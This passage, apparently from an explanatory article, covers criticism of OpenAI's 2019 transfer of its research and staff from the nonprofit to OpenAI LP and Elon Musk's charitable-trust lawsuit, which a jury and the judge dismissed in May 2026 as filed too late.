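The two boards also remain almost identical. At the time of the recapitalization, every Foundation director except Kolter was to serve on both. Within a year, by 28 October 2026, a second director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. It is unclear whether OpenAI met this deadline. Its page on its structure still describes the change as a future step, although the page includes directors who were not on the board in 2024.

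Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The dismissal of Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, though its failure supports his wider point. Experts and advocates quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* thought that the for-profit could end up making the decisions. A critic quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy doubted that essentially the same board could both follow a charitable mission and maximize a company's profits. The magazine noted that the Foundation is legally a public charity, so unlike private foundations, it does not have to pay out 5 per cent of its assets each year. That payout would be about $6.5 billion on a stake of $130 billion.

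The Foundation had one employee in 2024, and it is not yet clear how many it has hired since. Bloomberg Law reported in 2026 that the Foundation had named leaders for its work, but they may not be on its payroll, because California's agreement requires OpenAI Group to provide the Foundation with employees, technology and other support free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The return for 2026, which OpenAI would normally complete in November 2027, should show how many people the Foundation employs directly.

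## Criticism of the transfer and the lawsuit over it

Critics of the 2019 transfer say that the nonprofit received too little for what it gave up, that it had almost no work of its own afterwards, and that the public could no longer see OpenAI's finances. Much of the evidence on these points comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024. Musk, a co-founder, gave OpenAI about $38 million and left the nonprofit's board in February 2018. In May 2026 a federal court in Oakland, California, dismissed his claims because he had waited too long to sue. It did not decide whether the transfer was proper.

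### What the nonprofit received for its research and staff

One of the earliest objections came from Kevin Scott, chief technology officer of Microsoft, which later became OpenAI's largest investor. After Altman told Microsoft in March 2018 about a planned commercial venture in AI training hardware and services, Scott wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of the plan. He could not imagine that they had paid to gather researchers in an open project so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sent Musk's case to trial, cites the email as evidence. Scott was reacting to a plan that preceded OpenAI LP, but his objection applies equally well to the partnership.

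The order also cites a witness for OpenAI, who testified that in 2019 it transferred "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed at the nonprofit, along with all employees, although a few people stayed on the nonprofit's payroll. The testimony largely answers the question the Associated Press had left open about who owned the intellectual property. Nearly all of it went to the partnership, despite what OpenAI had told the tax authority.

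In return, the nonprofit got a small investment interest and the residual interest. According to the court's order, OpenAI set the partnership's profit cap "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would receive residual profits only above that amount. Microsoft could receive up to 20 times the $1 billion it invested in 2019, and up to six times the $2 billion it added in 2021 and the $10 billion it agreed to invest in 2023. The lower multiples on the later investments favored the nonprofit, but the 2023 cap was due to rise by 20 per cent a year from January 2025, which would have doubled it in about four years, and Musk called the cap "illusory".

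Nobody seems to have published a valuation of what the nonprofit contributed. Its accounts are a poor substitute, because the book value of its intangible assets probably leaves out most of the research, and the $91.5 million it spent from 2016 to 2018 includes rent, computing and any unsuccessful research. Local News Matters reported that Musk asked the court to make the defendants give up as much as $134 billion, but that claim was based on their gains over the years, not on the value of the assets in 2019.

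Neither David Schizer nor John Coates, who both testified as expert witnesses, put a value on the 2019 transfer in their reported testimony. Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got back. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that this opinion concerned Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 recapitalization. Microsoft's lawyer, Randall Jackson, objected that Schizer could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Coates, a Harvard law professor testifying for OpenAI, said some of Schizer's opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them.

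OpenAI's main reply was that the nonprofit had become very rich. In court, Brockman denied that the company had plundered it and called it "the most well-resourced nonprofit in history", with equity worth over $150 billion, according to TechCentral.ie. Jackson put the stake at $200 billion and asked Schizer whether there was any part of its mission OpenAI could not afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more money if the board had done its job. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the argument to a bank robber's defence that the bank still had $100 million.

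The size of the stake suggests that the nonprofit benefited from the arrangement, but not that the terms were fair when it accepted them. In 2019 nobody could know that the company would become so valuable, and the residual interest might easily have paid nothing. The research might also have been worth little without the investors' money. A fair price would reflect both possibilities, based on what people knew at the time.

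### A charity with little work of its own

In closing arguments on 14 May 2026, Molo told the jury that the Foundation had hired employees only a month before the trial and that it mainly made grants instead of doing AI research. Bloomberg's account, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), gives no headcount. The nonprofit's tax returns support the general point, since they show a tiny staff and spending that went mostly to grants.

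Musk said a small for-profit arm was acceptable so long as "the tail didn't wag the dog". By that standard, the problem began in 2019, because the partnership employed most of the staff from the day OpenAI announced it. Under cross-examination, however, Musk said the 2019 and 2021 investments were not a problem because the investors' returns were capped, though The Mendocino Voice reported that he thought a cap could be so high that it was no limit. His objection therefore depended on the caps as well as the relative size of the two organizations.

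OpenAI called Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer, to show that its structure was not unusual. Hemel had found that 92 per cent of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries. Some subsidiaries were much larger than their parents, and in most of the cases he examined the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit did. Local News Matters reported his example of the Hershey family trust, which runs a school for underprivileged children in Pennsylvania and owns the $30 billion chocolate company.

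Hemel's evidence is a stronger response to the complaint about size than to the complaint about activity. The Hershey trust still runs its school, and the chocolate company is a separate business that can help pay for the school. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, transferred the research it had been founded to do to its subsidiary.

OpenAI can reply that the nonprofit still pursued its mission by controlling the partnership, which is how it described GPT-3 and ChatGPT on its tax returns. That defense depends on how much control the nonprofit actually exercised. Natasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified to growing doubts about whether the board was meaningfully supervising the for-profit. The court's order also cites a restructuring plan that Altman shared with Microsoft in February 2022, which aimed in part to remove the nonprofit "from formal control" to reduce the risk that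 the charity would appear to serve private interests. OpenAI did not carry out that part of the plan, and the nonprofit still had legal control when the case came to trial.

### What donors and the public could see

Musk also argued that OpenAI's public statements about the partnership were "bare bones" and hid how weak the profit cap was and how much staff and intellectual property had left the nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote in the January order that no evidence suggested Altman had told Musk the specifics of the cap or told him that "substantially all" the assets had moved. Altman did tell Musk in March 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit". That may have been an honest warning about risk, but it did not indicate how much investors stood to gain if the company succeeded.

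Altman told Musk about OpenAI LP before announcing it, sending him a draft term sheet on 31 August 2018 and a draft of the announcement on 6 March 2019. Musk did not reply to either, but on 11 March he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit. The announcement said that most of OpenAI's staff now worked for the partnership.

The nonprofit's tax return for 2019 was another clue because it showed a sharp fall in spending, though OpenAI probably did not complete the return until November 2020. An attentive donor could have inferred from it that most of the work had moved, but not what the partnership spent or earned.

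The wider public had the same difficulty, because privately held companies generally do not have to publish accounts. OpenAI could therefore move its spending out of public view without breaking any disclosure rule. But the nonprofit had been a charity funded by tax-deductible gifts, and OpenAI later stopped offering its financial statements on request. The total profit cap, Microsoft's return limits and Brockman's testimony about the value of his stake entered the court record only because Musk sued. This is probably the best evidence for the complaint about disclosure, regardless of Musk's motives.

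### The claim that OpenAI broke a charitable trust

A charitable trust is a legal arrangement that ties property to a particular charitable purpose. Musk argued that his donations created one, on the conditions that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and would be open source. If they did, turning OpenAI into a profit-making business broke the trust.

Musk gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million towards office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. His rent payments continued for about 18 months after the transfer. The nonprofit and the partnership shared premises, so he was probably helping to pay for the partnership's office space, although the partnership reimbursed the nonprofit for shared facilities in 2020.

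Musk had trouble showing that his gifts came with conditions. He originally relied on a "Founding Agreement" with Altman but failed to produce it (Fortune, 2024), and he abandoned his remaining contract claim in October 2025. At trial he acknowledged that no contract governed his gifts. Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit." He said he had relied on OpenAI's founding mission and corporate charter.

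In its request for judgment without a trial, OpenAI (2025) used its tax returns as evidence against Musk. The returns and audited accounts reported no restricted donations of the kind he described, and OpenAI said he had access to them and never objected. It also argued that Musk was not legally the donor, because he had given through donor-advised funds, which hold money for later gifts to charity, and through YC.org, which collected donations while OpenAI was waiting for its tax exemption.

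In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring and called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026, she ruled that Musk could sue despite the intermediaries and that a jury should hear the dispute about his conditions, but she did not rule that a trust existed.

The most damaging documents for OpenAI were Brockman's private notes. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless his co-founders committed themselves to the nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic" about that structure. Two months later Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that it would be wrong to convert it into a company without Musk. Brockman testified that he had never promised Musk there would be no for-profit subsidiary,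 and described his journal as a place to "puzzle things out", including contradictory thoughts, Piedmont Exedra reported. The notes are good evidence that he doubted the nonprofit structure in 2017, but weaker evidence about the transfer, because in 2019 OpenAI put a company under the nonprofit's control instead of converting the nonprofit.

OpenAI also called a forensic accountant, Louis Dudney, who traced Musk's donations and testified that OpenAI had spent all of them on the nonprofit's mission. His testimony responds to a charge of misspending but does not settle whether the nonprofit could then transfer the research the donations had paid for.

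### Why OpenAI said it needed a company

OpenAI's first argument for the partnership was financial. The nonprofit received about $133.2 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, by OpenAI's count. Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, was seven and a half times as much. If advanced AI required as much computing as OpenAI expected, donations were unlikely to pay for it.

Musk had accepted much of this reasoning. In 2017 and early 2018 the founders discussed several ways to raise capital, and Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve as OpenAI's "cash cow". OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the founders had agreed they needed a for-profit entity and that Musk wanted to control it. Brockman gave a similar account and added that Musk wanted a much larger share of the equity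 than the others. Altman and Brockman both had a great deal to lose from the case, but the Tesla proposal is recorded in an email from the time.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, agreed that OpenAI needed enormous computing power to develop commercial products but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her objection makes sense if the mission was mainly to study and reduce the risks of AI, but it is less convincing if OpenAI had to build the most capable systems itself, as its leaders believed.

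Even if OpenAI was right about the cost, its need for capital is a strong argument for creating the partnership but a much weaker one for the terms the nonprofit accepted. OpenAI still had to decide what the nonprofit should contribute and on what terms. The nonprofit could in principle have kept its intellectual property and licensed it to the partnership, though investors might then have offered less.

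### The verdict of May 2026

The deadline for suing made the 2019 transfer a minor part of the case. Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024, and OpenAI argued that a three-year limit ruled out claims over any harm before August 2021. The judge had said in January that the limit was two years for the claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself at Musk's expense. Musk's lawyers therefore had reason to argue that the decisive wrong happened well after the transfer, or that he could not have discovered it sooner.

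The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer, Molo, told the jury in his opening that the founders had settled on a capped for-profit arm to support the nonprofit, and that news of a Microsoft deal in 2022 was the "gamechanger". Musk said he did not discover the full extent of the change until 2023. Focusing on these later events gave Musk a better chance of meeting the deadline for suing, but it also meant that his own side treated the creation of OpenAI LP as largely acceptable.

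On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The finding covered both claims before them, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury was advisory, so the decision was up to Gonzalez Rogers. She adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims the same day, saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Law360 expected a written ruling to follow.

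Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) pointed out that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. Because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, it also did not have to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI break a trust, or whether Musk's own conduct should defeat his claims. OpenAI won the case, but no court has found that the nonprofit received a fair return in 2019 or that the transfer was consistent with its charitable purpose.

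Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal. It is unclear whether he has done so or how far any appeal has progressed. To revive the claims, he would first have to overturn the finding that he sued too late.

California's attorney general can also enforce charitable trusts. Musk applied to bring a case on the state's behalf, but OpenAI told the court in 2025 that his application had failed.
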